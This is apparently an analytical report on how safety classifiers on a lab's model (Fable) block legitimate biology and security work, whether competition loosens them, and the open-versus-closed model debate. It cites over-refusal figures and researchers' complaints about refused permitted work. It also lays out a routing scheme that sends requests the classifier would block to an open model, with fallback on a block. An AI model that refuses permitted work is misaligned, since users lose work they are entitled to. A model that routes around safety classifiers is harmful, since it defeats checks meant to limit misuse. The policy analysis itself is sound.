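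Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August on a model that was already on sale, which allows a second test of this. If the filter had been driving biologists away, some should have come back. November is less useful for this because Fable 5.2 brought fewer blocks, a lower price and a better model at the same time. OpenRouter, Vercel and Anthropic probably have enough data to run this kind of test. A survey asking developers where they sent their last blocked request would also help.

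### The lab's dilemma

Strict filters may send harmless customers to models without filters, but loosening them makes the lab's own model more dangerous. These risks are not equal. If a filter drives away 1,000 biologists and one would-be poisoner, the biologists do no more harm with an open model than they did with Claude. The poisoner gets a model with fewer safeguards, but that model is also weaker as long as closed models are ahead. In the short run, the filter may therefore make the public safer even though the lab loses 1,000 harmless customers.

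Losing customers to open models also harms safety, but more slowly and less directly. The lab no longer sees those customers' traffic, so it can't warn them if someone steals their login. Their fees go to companies that may spend less on safeguards. The customers also write software, guides and training data for the open model that attackers can use too. If enough customers leave, a careful lab may have less money and less influence over how the industry treats dangerous abilities.

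A lab could keep more of the customers who leave over restrictions by relaxing its filters for work that open models such as GLM-5.3 can already do. Customers who left over the remaining filters would not be able to do the blocked work with an open model either.

Labs can also vet developers for access, but this works only if approval is quicker and easier than downloading an open model. A penetration tester who has to wait weeks for Anthropic's decision could have an open model working the same day.

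Mint reports that critics have long accused AI companies of exaggerating dangers to keep out cheaper open models. The restrictions on Fable are poorly suited to that goal, because each unnecessary block gives a customer a reason to try an open model. The accusation would be more plausible if a lab also asked the government to restrict open models.

Anthropic's position on open weights drew attention in July, when it was the only major lab that had not signed an open letter supporting them. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic had made the same case in June for its own model. Declining to sign is weak evidence that Anthropic wants a ban, since it may have thought the letter understated the risks. But Anthropic would gain from a law that removed its cheapest competitors, so it needs better evidence for such a law than a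 company without that interest would.

### Whether rivalry has loosened safeguards

Fable's filters have blocked fewer requests with each version, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to want this. Mint reports that Anthropic was competing closely with OpenAI for business customers while both companies prepared to go public. But the drop in blocked requests could mean that the filters became either looser or more accurate.

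To tell whether the classifier has improved or the lab has just loosened it, an outside tester would need to send the same set of harmful requests to both versions. Suppose the old version caught 95% of them and wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless requests, and the new one wrongly blocks 0.2%. If the new version still catches 95%, the classifier has improved, but if it catches 85%, the lab has given up some safety to please its customers. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but it has not published a comparison like this that outsiders could repeat.

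Even a drop in the catch rate wouldn't show that competition caused it, because the lab might have concluded that the blocked work was less dangerous than it had thought. Better evidence would be labs repeatedly loosening their filters soon after a competitor releases a less restricted model, or internal documents in which a lab gives lost sales as its reason.

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule comes closest to being an example of a lab relaxing a restriction because of competition. Anthropic relaxed the rule for some business customers after they objected, while OpenAI was offering zero retention to some of its own. Anthropic has not said that it feared losing sales to OpenAI, but without competitors it could have made its customers wait.

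The evidence that competition weakens safeguards is thin, and it concerns stored data more than what the models will do. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter safeguards than its predecessor at a lower price. Competition can also make safeguards a selling point. Mistral advertises its refusal rate, presumably because companies don't want their staff or customers to get help with attacks.

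### Using a closed and an open model together

Many developers don't need to choose. A small biotechnology firm could use Fable for its software and an open model for its virology, roughly like this:

1. A program on the firm's own machine checks each request for subjects that Fable usually blocks and for data that must stay in house. It sends those requests to the open model.
2. It sends everything else to Fable.
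3. If Fable's classifiers block one of these anyway, the program reads the reason in the response and tries the open model.
4. The program records which model wrote each answer, so that the staff can judge the two separately.

The first step matters because Anthropic charges for some biology requests that its filters block and, by default, keeps the text of a request for 30 days. Trying Fable first would cost the firm money and send out data it wants to keep in house.

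Developers can send only the restricted subjects to an open model, which lets them do lawful work that the closed model blocks but saves little money. If 4% of the large job above went to Mistral Large 4, the bill would fall from $160 to about $154. Dividing the work by difficulty would save much more. If the open model did the easiest 80% and Fable did the rest, the job would cost about $41. Labs now sell cheap closed models for the easier work too. PYMNTS reports that Meta's Muse Ember, priced at $0.10 per million input tokens, does repetitive work while a larger model plans.

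The arrangement has drawbacks. The firm has to test two models and watch for changes in both. If Fable blocks a request in the middle of a long job, the open model must continue without Claude's hidden reasoning. The firm also has to use the weaker model for the work Fable blocks, which may be its most important. A biologist who needs the best available model for drug design still has to apply to Anthropic's life-sciences programme.

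Some labs offer both closed and open models. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Meta published those of Muse Glimmer a year later. Publishing a less capable model adds little extra risk, and the lab can hope that developers who start with it will later pay for a stronger one. These releases help developers with privacy, price and continued access, but they help least with blocked subjects, because a lab that fears misuse won't publish the weights of its best hacking model. Mistral also reserves a specialised security version of Large 4 for selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense.

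### The case for open models and the reply

Clément Delangue argues for open models mainly on security grounds, saying that defenders everywhere can copy a method that works. He heads Hugging Face, which hosts these models, so he benefits when more people use them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a wider argument about control. NeuronFeed reports that he compared the present to the browser wars, when open alternatives kept any single company from controlling access to the web.

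Academic researchers have a more immediate interest because they may lose access to the models they study. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert called losing access to the best models for his work "appalling" and concluded from Fable's hidden limits that Anthropic was "anti-science". She also quotes a post by Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, who argued that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz objected to one company deciding "what questions we are allowed to ask" (Mint).

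Using an open model only partly resolves these objections. Researchers can examine the model's internal calculations and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights, which isn't guaranteed with any closed model. But they can't learn how well Fable does biology by studying GLM-5.3.

The labs' defenders can argue that most developers are rarely blocked. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output in tests of Fable 5.1, and those tests contain more hard science questions than most people ask. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, so many developers don't need Fable. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" but expected the company to adjust them, which it has since done.

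This is a good answer to the claim that filters make Fable a bad product, since for a programmer who builds shopping sites, the better code far outweighs the rare mistaken block. It answers Unutmaz poorly, because he could get nothing from the model at launch and it doesn't address his objection that one company decides. An open model lets developers decide for themselves, but it also gives that choice to everyone else who downloads it.
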